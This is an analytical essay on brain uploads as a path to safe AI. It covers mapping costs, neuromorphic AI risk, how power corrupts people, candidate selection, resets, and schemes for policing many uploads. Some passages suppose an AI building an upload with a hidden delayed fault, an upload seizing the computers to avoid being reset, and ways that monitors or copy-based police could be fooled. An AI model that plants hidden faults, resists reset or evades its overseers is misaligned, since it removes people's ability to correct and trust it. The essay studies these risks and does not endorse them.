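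The human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons as the male fly's nervous system. One team has simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, at less than a sixtieth of natural speed. But the team estimated the wiring from brain scans, so the simulation is not a copy of any particular person's brain. The simulation suggests that computing power is not the main obstacle, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) likewise identifies the main barrier as a lack of good experimental data.

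Experts needed more than 3.5 hours to correct the computer's tracing of each human neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 150 million working years. Better software is rapidly reducing this work. According to the summary's projections, mapping will cost about $1 per neuron by 2030, down from about $16,000 for the first worm. The summary's budget for a human map is $100 billion.

Even with a map, researchers would have to infer each neuron's behavior from its appearance, since Zanichelli and colleagues expect that nobody will ever record all the neurons in a living human brain. This problem is unsolved even in small animals. The field also has no standard test of whether an emulation is faithful, and the report leaves aside whether a copy would preserve someone's personality.

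### What partial knowledge might be good for

The research might give AI developers useful results long before anyone could make a faithful copy. Yudkowsky said this was why people at the workshops after the Singularity Institute's conference wanted uploads but didn't set out to build them. They feared that the neuroscience would first let somebody build neuromorphic AI, which would have neither a human upbringing nor accurate human emotions. Someone replied that he should weigh this risk against the small chance of finishing Friendly AI before other projects built something worse, and that nobody had published such a comparison.

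A participant in the 2010 thread proposed simulating only parts of brains, because a part is less likely than a whole person to make itself superintelligent. The critic replied that people would use the parts as tools to build better tools, and would eventually automate the work of improving them, which is the classic way to create a dangerous AI by accident.

The essay that considers emulation research harmful develops this argument most fully. It holds that solving nearly all of the problem would be wonderful, but that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of it would be harmful, and that most projects that make progress will end up in that range because some parts of the brain are much easier to understand than others. In practice, the results will arrive gradually and AI companies will be able to read them, though one can imagine a project that learns nothing about brains during the years it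 spends building a scanner and then gets all the data at once.

The essayist also expects researchers to fill the gaps in their knowledge with machine learning, training the unknown parts until the whole model works. That would be a bad way to preserve values, since it's easier to find something that makes a model capable than to find what makes a human brain human. The result might resemble a person for 30 seconds and then slowly become something else as it learned. A secret project could in theory produce an upload without helping anyone else, but the essayist doubts that such a large project could avoid leaks.

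Some kinds of research may be safer than others. In an earlier forum discussion, someone proposed improving brain scanners but not models of neurons, since uploads require both and a scan alone might be of little use for AI. Another participant objected that in the decades before the first upload woke up, people would surely train AI systems to imitate the patterns in the scans. The proposer answered that evolution had fitted the brain's wiring to biological neurons, so that wiring might not suit artificial ones, but conceded that training on brain activity could avoid this problem. The essayist is also somewhat inclined to make an exception for mapping the brain's wiring, which doesn't directly reveal how the brain learns.

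Some neuroscientists expect partial knowledge of the brain to help make AI safer. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) propose finding out what makes humans cooperative and hard to fool, and building those features into AI. They prefer this to copying a whole brain, partly because a copy with some physical details wrong could behave in unintended ways. They also look for projects that improve safety without making AI much more capable. That may be difficult, because a discovery about how people learn from others could make an AI both more considerate and more capable.

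The fear of neuromorphic AI was more urgent when nobody knew how to build a general AI. Developers have since built very capable systems by training large networks, without a working model of any animal's brain, so a partial emulation can no longer be what makes AI possible. It could still do harm if it showed a company how people learn a language from a tiny fraction of the text that a language model needs, because the company might then make its systems much more capable very quickly. Judging by the published brain models, which don't learn in anything like the way animals do, researchers don't seem close to discovering this.

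### Eth's comparison of three routes

Eth compares AI that programmers write from scratch, neuromorphic AI and uploads, in order of increasing similarity to a human brain. The more a system resembles a brain, the messier it is, and so the harder it is to align with goals that somebody has chosen. But a system that is very similar to a human brain also contains human values. Safety therefore falls at first and then rises steeply, in a J-shaped curve. Neuromorphic AI is the least safe of the three because it is messy like a brain but lacks human compassion.

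Bostrom had agreed that neuromorphic AI was the worst of the three, but he leaned towards developing AI written from scratch before the other two. He expected this kind of AI to become more powerful than uploads eventually, so humanity would have to survive its arrival sooner or later. If uploads came first, people would face two dangerous transitions instead of one.

Eth accepts that there would be two transitions but thinks the first would be fairly safe. When he wrote, seven billion human-level minds already existed, and none had taken over the world. An upload's messy brain would also be hard to improve, so people would probably have time to stop one that went wrong. The second transition would be the dangerous one, but Eth expects clever, ethical uploads to handle it better than we would. He argues that if they couldn't build a safe AI, biological humans would be even less likely to.

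That last argument is convincing only if the people who run uploads choose them for their ethics. Eth admits that in the economy Robin Hanson describes in *The Age of Em*, employers would choose uploads for their profitability. Hanson expects such workers to be careful and trustworthy, but also to live in a far more competitive world, where firms might neglect safety.

Eth doesn't recommend all research on emulation. He supports it only if it makes uploads more likely to come first without doing the same for neuromorphic AI. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this condition matters. Suppose that the chance of a good outcome is 50% if uploads come first, 30% if AI written from scratch does, and 15% if neuromorphic AI does. For every percentage point of probability that a project moves from AI written from scratch to uploads, the overall chance of a good outcome rises by 0.2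 points. For every point it moves to neuromorphic AI, the chance falls by 0.15 points. The project does more good than harm if

0.2 × (points moved to uploads) > 0.15 × (points moved to neuromorphic AI),

so it can afford to add up to 1.33 points to neuromorphic AI for each point it adds to uploads. The essayist would expect a typical project to do much worse than that.

Eth suggests nanoscale neural probes as a better project. Many of these devices would work at once in a living brain, each small enough to study the inside of synapses. He argues that a lot of the brain's information processing happens on this scale. Uploads need this detail and neuromorphic AI doesn't, so the probes should help uploads more. This is a sensible way to choose between technologies, but Eth recognises that the probes would also advance neuroscience in general. If they revealed how synapses learn, AI developers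 might benefit long before anyone had an upload.

The probes also remain speculative. Researchers can already get part of the information with expansion microscopy, in which they swell preserved brain tissue to several times its size so that an ordinary light microscope can pick out synapses and labelled proteins. This shows which molecules are present, but not what they do in a living brain.

### Which is likely to come first

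Eth could still treat the order of arrival as open in 2017, but it looks much less open now. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026) that the map of the male fly took ten years, including 44 person-years of correcting the computer's tracing by hand. Two days after the map was published in September 2026, a graduate student called Evan Smith, using only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for help, had a simulation of its 166,700 neurons steering a fly around the game Minecraft. He had not yet released the code, so outsiders couldn't check how much of the flying came from the fly's brain. Still, AI that can help one student build a neural simulation in two days has arrived before a faithful copy of a fly.

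Researchers completed the first map of a nervous system, with 302 neurons, in 1986, and a map of a fly's brain, with about 140,000, in 2024. The size of the largest complete map doubled about every 4.3 years over that period. Reaching a human brain would take about 19 more doublings, or some 80 years at that pace. Two maps are a poor basis for a forecast, and costs are now falling fast enough that a rich government could make the wait much shorter. Even so, it would be surprising if the first human upload arrived before AI that does most research better than people.

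Uploads could still come first if governments stopped AI development for long enough. Otherwise, AI will probably help make them. Some of this help doesn't require an AI with good values. For example, if an AI traces neurons through images, people can check a sample of its work.

Asking a powerful AI to produce the whole upload, as Yudkowsky imagined, would be much riskier. Few people could follow how the AI had simplified billions of neurons, so people would have to judge the upload mainly by talking to it. If the AI had goals of its own, it could give the upload a fault that appeared only after years, or only when the upload had power. People would then need to trust the AI before they could trust the upload, even though they had hoped to use the upload to learn how to make AI trustworthy.

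## Whether a human is safe with great speed and power

A perfect copy of a decent person, if never altered, would still be only a decent person. People trust decent people with children, law courts and nuclear weapons, but nobody has ever given one person a century of extra thinking time or enough power to hold back every rival project. The plan to let uploads solve the hard part of Friendly AI might require both.

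### How good the person has to be

The essay *3. Uploading* criticizes some LessWrong writers for thinking that humans must be aligned with human values because they have them. Joseph Stalin had human desires too, and if having them were enough, nobody would need locks or police. Wanting good things for yourself is different from wanting other people to have what they want. The second attitude is unusual enough to have its own name, love, and the writer thinks even very good parents are not completely selfless.

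The writer defines a well-aligned agent as one with no self-interested desires. Its only final goal is whatever is best for the people it serves, and it protects itself only so that it can go on helping them. The writer compares such an agent to an angel and concludes that no upload is aligned. This view goes further than the claim that safe uploads are as hard as Friendly AI, because it holds that giving an upload the morals of an angel would be technically harder than giving them to an AI, and that somebody would also have to persuade all the uploads to accept the treatment.

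If that is what alignment means, the conclusion is right and applies to everyone who has ever lived. But the separability claim requires only someone who stays decent enough for long enough to finish a particular job, such as finding out how to make a superintelligence safe. A fairly selfish person could do this well, because a hostile superintelligence would threaten uploads too. Similarly, trustees look after other people's money without loving them, partly because somebody checks the accounts.

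The longer an upload's job lasts, the lower its yearly risk of going seriously wrong must be. For an 80% chance of getting through a century without going seriously wrong, the risk in each subjective year can't be more than about 0.22%. For the same chance over a ten-year job, it can be as high as 2.2%.

The amount of power matters too. A vain or greedy researcher in a sealed computer can't do much damage if other people check the work. Dai's plan relies on a singleton, whose head would have nobody to check their work and would have to give up power when it was done. The essay is most persuasive about this kind of upload. Dictators want security, admiration and the ability to make others live as they think right, as well as luxury, so an uploaded dictator might not be satisfied with virtual palaces and servants, even though these cost almost nothing. Dictators almost never retire, because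 they have made too many enemies to be safe without power. A kind ruler would have fewer enemies, but would still have made some by shutting down every rival AI project.

A reader of the essay suggested monitoring and editing an uploaded human in a laboratory, with full access to the simulated brain. The reader called this dystopian but would accept it if humanity's survival depended on it. Monitoring might work while the upload was weak, but editing would bring back all the problems of altering a mind.

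### Accidents over a very long life

A well-meaning upload could still make a terrible mistake. In a forum discussion of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, one participant preferred a moratorium on AI to uploads, and uploads to a superintelligence made by machine learning. This participant thought uploads were significantly more likely to be safe because they would presumably think and act much more like biological humans. Another participant agreed with this order but thought a moratorium was far better than either alternative. This second participant thought uploads would probably be safer than machine-learned superintelligence, but not safe enough to prevent a catastrophe, and that getting them first might gain only a few years.

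The opponent worried about the gap in power, arguing that even the nicest human, if raised to superintelligence and run for millions of subjective years, could accidentally destroy everyone in a "little physics experiment". Such a person might also upload everyone into a hive mind because that seemed best and because talking to people at one word per week was so boring.

The reply was that a vastly superhuman mind should also be vastly better at assessing risks and reflecting on morality. Anyone who thought even this plan was unlikely to work should think alignment almost hopeless, and a temporary pause would then only delay the disaster. The opponent accepted that and wanted the pause to last indefinitely, or at least until there was a global consensus to go ahead.

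Both sides were talking mostly about enhanced uploads. An unenhanced upload would have no special talent for avoiding mistakes, though it would have more time to check its work. But it wouldn't need to run for millions of years either. Suppose it has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe by accident in each subjective year. Over a million years, the total risk is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%,

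but over a century it is only about 0.01%. At 50 times human speed, it would take 20,000 calendar years to live through a million subjective ones. So the argument from accidents is a good reason not to leave anybody in charge forever, but a weak objection to a century of research. A researcher in a computer also can't carry out a physics experiment unless somebody outside agrees to build it.

### What power does to people in experiments

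Deliberate abuse could happen much sooner than that. The essay points out that very few autocrats have served their citizens well, but concedes that they may be a biased sample. Perhaps bad people seek power, rather than power making people worse. Experimenters can separate these two explanations by giving people power at random.

*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) studied 478 students at a Swiss business school. Of these, 162 were made leaders, and each divided money with one or three anonymous followers in the same room. By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower got 190. The leader could instead take an extra 50 points, but this cost the follower 60, so the group's total fell. Some leaders could also choose to take an extra 150 points, which cost their followers 180.

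The researchers estimated how likely leaders were to choose either of these harmful options:

| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Without the further option | 39% | 61% |
| With the further option | 59% | 78% |

In a second experiment, they first asked 270 students what a responsible leader would do. Only about 3% chose the harmful option, and everyone saw the poll results. The researchers then analysed the decisions of 168 leaders over 15 rounds. They gave 72 of these leaders more followers after the fifth round and a more harmful option after the tenth. Among leaders who hadn't endorsed the harmful option in the poll, 47% of those whose power stayed the same never used it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those who gained power.

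Leaders who scored high on a test of honesty behaved better at first, but the researchers found no sign that honesty protected them from the effects of power. Power affected leaders with high testosterone more than twice as strongly as it affected those with low testosterone. Since an upload has no glands, its makers would have to simulate its hormones, and they might be tempted to turn the testosterone down, but that would alter the upload's mind.

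Power, as the researchers defined it, was partly temptation, because the further option tripled what a leader could gain by behaving badly. With three followers, the loss of 60 points came to 20 each, and many people may find it easier to take a little from several people than a lot from one. The results are just as relevant to uploads, because somebody who ruled the world would have much more to gain and could spread the losses over billions of people.

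Other experiments suggest how power has this effect. Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, also varied the number of followers, and found that leaders with more followers reasoned about moral questions in a less principled way. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes a study in which all 206 people heard that they had the best score for leadership, but the researchers told only half of them that they would be the boss in a group task. The researchers concluded that this kind of power makes people more narcissistic.

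But power doesn't seem to affect everyone in the same way. Katherine DeCelles and her co-authors, in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), measured moral identity, which is how much being fair, caring and so on matters to people's sense of themselves. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts* describes their experiment with 102 undergraduates, some of whom wrote about a time when they had felt powerful while the rest wrote about an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to ten points from a shared pool. More points meant a better chance of winning $100, but if the students took too many in total, nobody would win. Those who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took 7.5 and those with a strong one took about 5.5.

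If this is right, power makes some people better, and the makers of an upload should look for such a person. But remembering power differs from having it. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* reports three studies that used common methods of this kind, and in the first two the methods did not make people feel significantly more or less powerful. Bendahan and colleagues gave their leaders real power over real money, which makes their less comforting result more convincing.

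Both experiments are very different from giving an upload enough power to rule the world. The Swiss leaders earned about $16 on average in the first experiment and $59 in the second, and every option they chose was within the rules. Most people who took a few dollars from another student would surely refuse to hurt millions of people. The leaders were also anonymous, whereas an upload's makers could watch everything it did until it became too powerful for them to stop. But the experiments left little time for power to change the leaders, while a ruler may have decades to get used to being obeyed and an upload could have centuries.

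### Growing older than anyone has

In *The Rank-Order Consistency of Personality Traits From Childhood to Old Age* (2000), Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio combined 152 studies that had tested people's personalities more than once. They estimated the correlation between scores about seven years apart, which would be 1 if everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. It was 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70, so people become more consistent as they get older but don't stop changing.

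Over longer periods the evidence is mixed. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris and colleagues, 2016) compared teachers' ratings of Scottish schoolchildren with ratings of 174 of the same people 63 years later, and found hardly any relationship, perhaps partly because different people did the rating. But *Political Attitudes Over the Life Span* (Alwin, Cohen and Newcomb, 1991) studied women who had become more liberal at Bennington College in the 1930s, and found that most had kept these views for about 50 years. The women had often chosen husbands and friends who shared their politics, which probably helped.

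Traits and political opinions are not the same as exact preferences. A shy man can become outgoing without caring less about other people. Still, the Bennington study suggests that a person's values may stay the same partly because the people around them do, and an upload might lose that support on its first day.

A researcher uploaded at 40 who then worked for a hundred subjective years would have 140 years of memories, more than any human has ever had. In a forum argument about whether uploads would stay altruistic, one participant said a faithful copy of an altruist would certainly still be one in the first minute after waking. Another was more worried about the 999,999th minute. That is less than two years of subjective time, and ordinary people stay altruistic for much longer. But at 50 times human speed, those two years would pass in about two weeks of real time, so the makers wouldn't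 have long to notice a change.

### Whom to upload first

In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) compare choosing the first upload to choosing a god. They want a volunteer between 21 and 65 who has been happy for a long time, cares about other people's welfare and isn't much interested in power. They would exclude anyone with a serious brain injury, a violent criminal record or certain psychiatric diagnoses, including antisocial and narcissistic personality disorder. They would also exclude members of the research team and their families, who might feel pressured to volunteer.

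Selection would have three stages. The project would first advertise as widely as possible and collect basic information, including a short essay on why each applicant wanted to be uploaded. The remaining applicants would take personality tests, which the paper says should be somewhat long and tedious to put off people who weren't very interested. Finally, a small group would live with the researchers for as long as the project could afford, so the researchers could see what they were really like and the applicants could change their minds.

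The last stage is the most useful, because it's hard to pretend to be kind for a year. The tedious tests could do harm, because the person most willing to put up with them may be the one who most wants power. None of the stages shows how somebody behaves after getting power. Nearly all the Swiss leaders gave the right answer when the researchers asked what a responsible leader would do. The project could learn more by having applicants play similar games for large sums while believing they were anonymous.

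How much screening helps also depends on how many applicants would abuse great power. Suppose the tests reject 90% of those who would and 20% of those who wouldn't. If 1% of applicants would abuse it, only about one in 800 of those who pass will be dangerous. If half would, one in nine will be. Psychiatric tests can therefore help if the danger comes from a few unusual people, but they are much less useful if great power would corrupt ordinary people.

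One sceptic of uploading argued that anybody who volunteered would be "deeply atypical and potentially a dangerous fanatic", because scanning would probably destroy the brain and the copy might not work properly. Others replied that astronauts and soldiers accept great risks, and that 31 climbers died on Nanga Parbat before anyone reached the top. The sceptic answered that astronauts expect to come home, whereas a destructive scan is certain to kill the body. The project would also need people who could do the research, which would leave very few candidates.

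Some evidence supports this worry. Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, found that Machiavellian people, who tend to be manipulative and cynical, are more likely to approve of uploading, though they had expected to find this for psychopathy instead. But people who approve of uploading may not volunteer to die for it, and a tendency across a whole sample is weak evidence about the few people who would pass a long selection. If volunteering raised the share of dangerous applicants from 1% to 10%, the tests in the example would still reduce it to about 1.4%.

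One reply to the sceptic was that people about to die anyway would have little to lose. This would make volunteering much less strange, but somebody with only weeks to live couldn't spend a year with the researchers first.

The paper favors uploading several AI safety researchers at once, in case one of them goes wrong. But it calls it highly probable that a deathless upload will turn against its makers at some point. If so, choosing a good person can only delay the danger, and the delay has to be long enough to do the research.

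### Loneliness at high speed

People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, or one word every 0.4 seconds. To an upload running at 50 times human speed, each word would seem to take 20 seconds. If it sent an email and got an answer a day later, the wait would feel like 50 days. That speed-up would be enough to make conversation miserable, though the complaint about hearing one word per week would require a speed-up of about 1.5 million.

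The upload could slow down to talk to its family. Suppose it spends two hours with them at normal speed in every subjective week. The other 166 hours of its week take 3.3 calendar hours, so the whole week takes 5.3 hours, and its average speed falls from 50 to about 32 times that of a human. The family would have to be available for two hours out of every 5.3, day and night. They would probably agree to much less, and the upload would then go subjective months or years without seeing them.

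The longest single spaceflight so far lasted 437 days, and the cosmonaut, Valeri Polyakov, had other people with him. An upload running at 50 times human speed would experience that much time in less than nine days. It could also have company if its makers uploaded several people and ran them at the same speed, which is another reason to upload a team, preferably of people who already like each other.

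Boredom might also weaken an upload's concern for ordinary people. In the argument about altruism, one participant asked readers to imagine a party where they could predict every dull conversation, then to imagine that the party was the whole world and nobody could leave. Another replied that they didn't want even boring people to suffer, and saw no reason why running on a computer would change that. This seems right for a person who simply moves to a computer, but it's less obvious for somebody who has barely spoken to a biological human in 80 years.

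### What a reset costs

Restoring a saved copy would undo the loneliness and any change in values. But each new copy would have to catch up on its predecessors' notes, which limits how much work a researcher could do.

Suppose the team resets a researcher every *R* subjective years, and that learning the results of one year's work takes a fraction *r* of a year. If the notes already contain *W* years of work, the new copy spends *rW* years reading them and has *R* − *rW* years left to add to them. Progress stops when reading takes up all the time, which happens when

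*W* = *R* / *r*.

With a reset every five years and *r* = 0.1, the limit is 50 years of work. After a century, or 20 resets, the researcher would have done about 44 years' worth. A second century would add only about five more. Resetting every year would protect the person's values better but lower the limit to ten years.

Biological researchers face a similar limit because they die and their students have to start again. They get around it by specialising and by writing textbooks, which let a student learn in a week what took somebody years to discover. Uploads could do the same. If good textbooks reduced *r* to 0.02, the limit with five-year resets would rise to 250 years, and a century would produce about 83 years' worth of work. Textbooks work best for results that people can write down, and may not convey the judgement that experienced researchers develop about which ideas are worth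 trying. A team looking for subtle mistakes in a theory of alignment would badly need that judgement.

The team could instead save a new copy every few years and go back to the latest one that had passed an examination. The upload would keep most of what it had learned, but also any change the examiners missed.

The upload may not want to be reset. After four years with its colleagues, it would have friendships and ideas that the saved copy lacked. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues note in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* that people who fear death are more likely to approve of uploading. A volunteer who had agreed to the scan in order to live forever might see each reset as a small death, and would have a strong personal reason to take control of the computers before the next one.

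## Keeping order among many uploads

A team could upload a decent person, copy her faithfully and reset her before she changed, and still fail because somebody else's uploads enhanced themselves recklessly or multiplied without limit. The earlier calculation used a 0.7 chance that somebody would keep such rivals under control. The reader who started the 2013 LessWrong thread couldn't imagine uploads ending well unless a friendly AGI was in charge of them.

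### Why the regulator would have to be flawless

The reader granted that the first upload might be incredibly nice. But the second, the third or the twenty-fifth might enhance itself and take over. Even if people found a way to prevent that, the reader expected trouble for these reasons:

1. Uploads copy themselves to get work done, and some are more willing or able to do so than others.
2. Their copies inherit this tendency, so it spreads. When processors and memory run short, uploads have to fight for them to stay alive.
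3. Uploads can also rewrite themselves and pass on the changes, so they evolve much faster than animals do.
4. People outside are too slow to supervise them. At a million times human speed, the uploads live through about a month while somebody swings an axe at the power cable.
5. The regulator therefore has to run inside the system. If it can copy itself, it will start to evolve too. If outsiders can alter it, somebody will hijack it, and if it can alter itself, nobody can predict what it will become.
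6. It has to control trillions of uploads for millions of subjective years without making a single mistake.

The reader also feared that a dangerous idea could spread through the uploads like a virus. A commenter replied that this happens to humans all the time, and that other humans mostly keep the affected people under control. Human societies survive a lot of disorder, so it matters which of a regulator's mistakes would be survivable.

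### How fast a variant could take over

These numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that one upload in 1,000 has a trait that makes it produce 1% more copies than the others in each cycle of copying, and that its copies inherit the trait. After *n* cycles, the ratio of uploads with the trait to uploads without it is

1.01ⁿ / 999

The two groups are equal in size after about 694 cycles, when 1.01ⁿ = 999. If each cycle lasts a subjective month, that is about 58 subjective years. At 1,000 times human speed, this takes three weeks, so the makeup of the population could change while a human supervisor is on holiday. At five times human speed, it would take more than 11 years.

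Police who were uploads would have the whole 58 years. *ems evolve* (2017), a blog post about selection among uploads, suggests that they could wait until rule-breakers made up 1 or 2% of the population and then suppress them. Most laws likewise aim to keep crime at a tolerable level rather than abolish it. In the example, the variant would reach 1% after about 232 cycles, and the police would then have 38 subjective years before it reached half.

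According to the post, an altered copy of an existing upload would probably gain only a little efficiency, so the fastest uploads would have plenty of time to react. This seems right for a copy that merely likes working longer hours. But a copy that had made itself much more intelligent might learn to hide from the police, or to beat them, long before its kind reached 1%.

Some crimes are also too dangerous to tolerate at any level. If each upload had a one-in-a-million chance per subjective year of building a hostile superintelligence without the police noticing, this would happen a million times a year among a trillion uploads, but only about once in 200 years among the 5,000 that the 2026 memo estimates. A regulator would therefore gain a great deal from keeping the population small.

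### How long order has to last

If *p* is the chance that order breaks down beyond repair in any subjective year, the chance that it lasts for *T* subjective years is (1 − *p*)ᵀ. A 90% chance of lasting a million years requires *p* to be about 1 in 10 million, while a 90% chance of lasting 100 years requires only about 1 in 1,000.

Nobody could show that an institution met the first standard, because written records go back only about 5,000 years. The second is demanding but not absurd. A few universities have lasted more than 900 years, though many other institutions from the same period have disappeared. However, no university has ever had to prevent its members from taking over the world.

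The million years come from the reader's assumption about speed. At a million times human speed, they pass in one calendar year. At 50 times, a century of research takes two calendar years, and if it succeeds, the regulator is no longer needed. If uploads are only a stage on the way to safe AI, as Salamon thought, nobody has to keep order among them forever. The 2013 argument is a good one against a permanent civilisation of very fast uploads, but much weaker against a few thousand slower ones working for a century, provided that somebody can stop everyone else from running more or faster uploads.

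### Letting uploads compete

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) expected selection among copies and thought people should accept it. He imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether there are more people like her. If somebody offers to pay for a copy, she agrees as long as the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. Just a few uploads like her could drive lawyers' wages down to the lowest that any of them would accept. A large fraction of contract lawyers would then be copies of one person.

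The uploads that spread would be capable people who value life even when it is hard or short. Lenders would speed this up by seeking candidates with extreme and pliable values, who would be the most likely to repay their loans. Uploads that copied themselves wildly because they liked company would become numerous for a while, but in the long run they would lose out to uploads that invested more carefully and gave up every pleasure that didn't pay for itself.

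Hanson thought a ban on developing or copying uploads would only delay both, because another country would develop uploads or people would copy themselves secretly using cryptography. If governments allowed copying, total wealth would grow, and people with shares in firms that lent to uploads could stop working and still get richer. To keep the peace, he recommended integrating uploads fully into society. He argued that short people could murder all the tall people but don't, partly because some of their best friends are tall, while slaves and other segregated groups have rebelled much more often.

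This sensibly explains why most groups don't revolt, but short and tall people live at the same speed, whereas very fast uploads could hardly hold a conversation with biological friends. The wage competition Hanson expected also depends on uploads arriving before human-level AI. He expected early uploads to write novels and do mathematics, and language models already do some of this work. Few employers would pay for 20,000 chips to run one novelist, so the competition could be weaker than he expected.

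More importantly, Hanson's plan gives up the advantage uploads were supposed to have. The separability claim depends on uploads keeping human values until someone has the theory, but Hanson expects their values to evolve quickly.

But selection might not change the values that matter most. Christiano argued in *why might the future be good* that if agents expand because expansion is useful for whatever they want, natural selection does not favour one set of values over another. An altruist who wants to help people in a thousand years has as much reason to make copies now as an egoist. A commenter pointed out that this assumes such far-sighted agents will appear before much more evolution takes place, will still be altruistic, and will outcompete agents who plan only for the short term.

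Careful selection of the first uploads would help with the first two assumptions. The last is harder to satisfy once enhancement becomes possible. In another forum exchange, someone argued that people with simple values, or with no interest in the distant future, would adopt each new AI before anyone had made it safe, while more careful people fell behind. Ordinary copying doesn't create this problem, because it preserves complicated values as accurately as simple ones. But an upload that didn't care whether its values survived an enhancement could enhance itself years before one that did.

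### Police made of copies

Shulman thought that competition would favour his self-sacrificing superorganisms. The same readiness for sacrifice could make copies reliable police. A government would save a person's state, then put many copies through psychological tests and staged situations while it monitored their software directly. If they proved loyal, it could staff a whole police force from that saved state. Each officer would work briefly before the government deleted it and started a fresh copy, as in Dai's periodic resets.

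Copying every officer from the original file avoids the 2013 reader's worry that a regulator able to copy itself would evolve. Evolution requires changes to pass from one generation to the next, and these officers pass none on.

The method could also enforce treaties. Shulman imagined two countries that distrust each other, each with a government made of copies. They would form inspection teams with members from both sides, run them inside open-source software that prevented tampering, and allow them to send only short, public messages. Any member could raise the alarm. Regular resets would erase the military secrets that the inspectors had seen, so neither country would need to fear letting them in. If more and more countries joined, they would form a singleton without anyone having to conquer the world.

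There could be one such inspector for each of the other residents. Shulman recognised that the inspectors could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny, depending on who chose the file they were copied from.

The arrangement has practical weaknesses too. Criminals would remember what they had learned about the police, while the police would have to rely on notes about the criminals. A gang that stole the upload file could test lies on it until one worked, and that lie would then probably work on every officer. Copying the officers from several unrelated people would reduce this danger.

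Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs* that evolution and human organisations both achieve much more loyalty in small groups than in large ones, which suggests that shared values are hard to maintain. Copies that adapt to different jobs can't easily merge what they have learned, so a group that keeps restarting from the same file would innovate less. He thought property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits more easily. For example, an upload could agree before making a copy that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay to live.

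These are good reasons to doubt that competition by itself would produce a worldwide superorganism. They matter less for a police force, which can learn of new inventions from other people and doesn't have to make a profit. Property rights also need somebody to enforce them, and copies with known motives might be good at that. But even a perfectly loyal police force would eventually face opponents it didn't understand if rivals outside its reach kept innovating.

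### An overseer with a head start

In *First human upload as AI Nanny*, Alexey Turchin proposes having one upload watch the whole world. The candidate would prepare for years by studying moral philosophy, programming and AI safety, would be happy to exist as many copies that often restart, and would agree to die in the scan. The copies would run a surveillance system on most of the world's computers and stop anyone who tried to build a superintelligence. Narrow AI, which can do only particular tasks, would record the upload's thoughts, restrain its anger, reward useful behaviour and look for signs of mental illness. Turchin would prefer a council of different minds but thinks one person might be enough.

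Turchin admits he knows of no suitable person, and that somebody who looked ideal might be a psychopath. A large search could make this worse, because the candidate who seemed most saintly out of 10,000 might be the best actor. So much power might corrupt even a sincere candidate, and software that kept adjusting the upload's emotions could change its values. Turchin considers an intelligence agency equipped with narrow AI more realistic in the near term, and such an agency could do its work without uploads.

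Whoever ran it, a singleton would have to find unauthorised uploads and shut them down before they became too strong. Dai hoped that a government project with a long lead would make this possible, but the objection was that many institutions would soon have the same technology. At first, an upload running on 20,000 H100 chips would be difficult to hide because it would use about 14 megawatts, as much as roughly 10,000 American homes. But if the power needed halved every two years, after 20 years an upload would need about 14 kilowatts and could run in a garage.

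*ems evolve* similarly predicts that governments will find uploading fairly easy to regulate while it needs specialised equipment, and very hard once people can make that equipment at home. The post gives the phase-out of CFCs, which damaged the ozone layer, as the main example of successful global cooperation. The results for carbon emissions, nuclear weapons and drugs in sport have been much less clear.

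A window of 20 years might be enough, because even at five times human speed, uploads could do a century of research in that time. The inspectors would also have to watch for AI training, because a rival could use the same chips for it. A powerful state wouldn't need to hide its uploads. The singleton would have to persuade that state to accept inspectors, as in Shulman's scheme, or force it to, which might mean war.

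### What control would do to the uploads

All these plans involve treating uploads in ways that would be monstrous if they were biological people. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, illustrate the moral problem with a fictional emulation called Emma. In 2080, a company builds her from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. It gets her mind working by trial and error, which puts her through the equivalent of over a million years in states like dreaming or psychosis. The company then makes her believe she has escaped, to see whether she tries to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tries again. It also subjects her to betrayal and bereavement to test whether her goals change.

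Bradley and Saad argue that the company plausibly wrongs Emma in ten ways. It creates her as a tool, destroys many of her copies, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, spies on her, exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and gives her no political voice. They add that there may be other harms nobody has thought of, including some that humans can't experience. They want developers to deal with these problems before going ahead, though they don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible.

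Several of the ten closely resemble the safety measures that defenders of uploads recommend. Running an upload on a sealed computer confines it, staging a test deceives it, resetting it may destroy it, and banning enhancement stunts it. Saving every copy instead of deleting it wouldn't fully solve the problem, because somebody would have to decide when to run those people again and for how long.

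Bradley and Saad argue that the company can't justify the harm by saying that Emma's life contains enough pleasure to make up for it. They use an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel: you can't justify punching a colleague in the nose by pointing out that you once supported her pay rise. A happy life for the final Emma also can't compensate the earlier Emmas, who no longer exist. The company might also say that a crueller rival would otherwise get there first, but if every company reasons like this, they create the race that they use as an excuse. A secure singleton couldn't use this excuse, because it would have no rivals.

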